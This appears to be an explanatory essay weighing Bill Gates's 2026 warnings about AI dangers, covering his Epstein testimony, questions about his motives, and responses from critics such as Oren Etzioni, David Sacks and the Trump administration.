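Jeffrey Epstein was a financier who pleaded guilty in 2008 to sex crimes, one of them involving a minor. He died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. Gates began meeting him in 2011, after the conviction, and says the relationship ended in 2014. The US Department of Justice released a large collection of Epstein's files early in 2026, which brought new attention to their meetings. Gates pulled out of an AI conference that February.

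The House Oversight Committee questioned Gates in private for about six hours on 10 June and published the transcript on 23 June. According to ABC News' *Bill Gates told House panel Epstein was plotting to blackmail him* (2026), Gates said he had hoped Epstein's wealthy contacts would donate to global health. He knew at the time that Epstein had a conviction "of a sexual nature" but didn't look into the details. He told the committee that he had never victimised anyone or seen Epstein commit a crime.

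Gates also said that Epstein later tried to use information about Gates's extramarital affairs to force his way back into Gates's life. He described "veiled" threats through an adviser, but said that Epstein never threatened him explicitly and that he was not blackmailed. A secret of this kind can give someone power over a witness, but this one has lost most of that power because it is now in a public transcript.

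In *Gates confronts the Epstein questions hanging over his AI push*, Fried (2026) asked Gates whether the controversy might reduce his credibility or lead people to dismiss his arguments. Gates compared it with the antitrust trial, when "my promotion of PCs was somewhat reduced", and with his divorce, which he said had done the same to his work on African health. He then called his dealings with Epstein "a huge mistake", said he had changed, and invited people to judge him on the record.

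The comparison covers only how a scandal can drown out a message, as happened to Gates's work on African health. A scandal can also give people a reason to doubt the messenger's judgement, and Gates said little about that beyond promising to be careful.

One of Gates's admissions about Epstein bears on whether AI leaders are worried, though most of the affair does not. Gates told the committee that he was so focused on raising money for global health that he let this goal "override my better judgment". He also thought that Epstein's other prominent acquaintances had helped give him an "image of legitimacy". By his own account, he misjudged a powerful man he was meeting in private because he wanted something for a good cause. With AI he again has a cause, and he is again asking the public to trust his impression of powerful people.

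The warning sign about Epstein was a criminal conviction, which Gates knew about and failed to investigate. But his impression of the AI leaders fits much of what others have found, including accounts from employees who described alarm inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so readers don't have to rely on his judgement of character alone.

The scandal also gives him a motive to seek attention. People he has spoken to told Olson that his campaign was a "comeback tour" to rebuild his legacy. If he wants to be remembered for the warning, he has a reason to make it dramatic and to describe himself as "sort of the first one" to give it. But if Gates only wanted to repair his reputation, he could have chosen a safer subject, such as malaria, on which hardly anyone disagrees with him. Instead he chose one that sets him against the White House and much of his own industry, when each interview was likely to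 include a question about Epstein.

### What do his critics say?

Of Gates's critics, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni agrees with him most. *Bill Gates in his own words* (Bishop and Cook, 2026) gives the title of Etzioni's response, which credits Gates with the "right diagnosis but the wrong prescription". Etzioni made the same argument to Hutchinson for ABC News. He objects mostly to the taxes and the new agencies.

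Etzioni was the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation that Gates's old partner Paul Allen funded. He knows enough about AI to judge Gates's account of the dangers, and he accepted much of it, which is useful support for Gates's opinion. It doesn't support Gates's claim about AI leaders' private fears, because Etzioni was responding to an essay about AI and not describing what those leaders had told him.

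Etzioni accused Gates of contradicting himself. Gates wrote that "we do not have the luxury of moving slowly", yet he wants to hold AI back until governments have built new institutions. The contradiction disappears if Gates means that governments should move quickly and AI companies more slowly. But there is still a practical problem, because Gates expects the institutions to take years and thinks a worldwide slowdown is unlikely. Etzioni thinks there is still time to act, but that it may be too late in three years.

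The Trump administration disagrees with Gates more fundamentally. Klein attributed Washington's faith in lawsuits and corporate self-interest to President Trump, his adviser David Sacks and, to a degree, Jensen Huang. If they are right, AI is a fairly ordinary dangerous product, and Gates has mistaken AI leaders' normal caution for something worse. Gates ridiculed the idea of relying on lawsuits. "Say you kill 100 million people. You want to use a lawsuit?" he asked, as Olson reported.

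This is a good line, but it assumes that AI could kill 100 million people, which his critics dispute. His comparison with medicines and aircraft is a better reply because it also applies to much smaller disasters. A plane crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people, and governments still don't leave aviation safety to the courts.

Gates also told CBS News that Trump's views reflected a wider problem, because "most of society is still not aware of how quickly it's moving." That may be true of most voters, but Huang and Sacks know how fast AI is moving and draw a different conclusion. Huang's company sells the chips that make the progress possible, and Sacks invested in technology companies before he joined the administration.

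In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would suit it, which economists call regulatory capture. If Sacks is right about the industry's warnings, Gates may be accurately repeating worries that the leaders only pretended to have when they spoke to him. *Decoder*'s host raised the related suspicion that the warnings are marketing.

Gates insisted that the warnings were not public relations, and he cited the companies' early history as evidence. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 because they feared what would happen if the technology became too powerful, and DeepMind's founders pressed Google for special safeguards. Both groups took these precautions years before they had a chatbot to advertise, so marketing can't fully explain their fears, though it might still explain how they talk about those fears now. The argument applies only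 to founders, who are a small part of the industry and in several cases have left the companies they started.

Another objection is that people have worried about every major technology, and society coped each time. Gates himself gave this as a reason for confidence in 2023, but on *Decoder* he complained that outsiders use it to dismiss the warnings without examining them. He told The New York Times that the AI era was "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different" and admitted that this was "a hell of a claim".

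Gates's best reason for changing his view is that AI can replace human thinking. But that was already the long-term prospect in 2023, when GPT-4 could pass professional exams and he still expected society to adapt. Since then he has seen how quickly the models improve. Critics can reasonably point out that he was just as confident when he held the opposite view.
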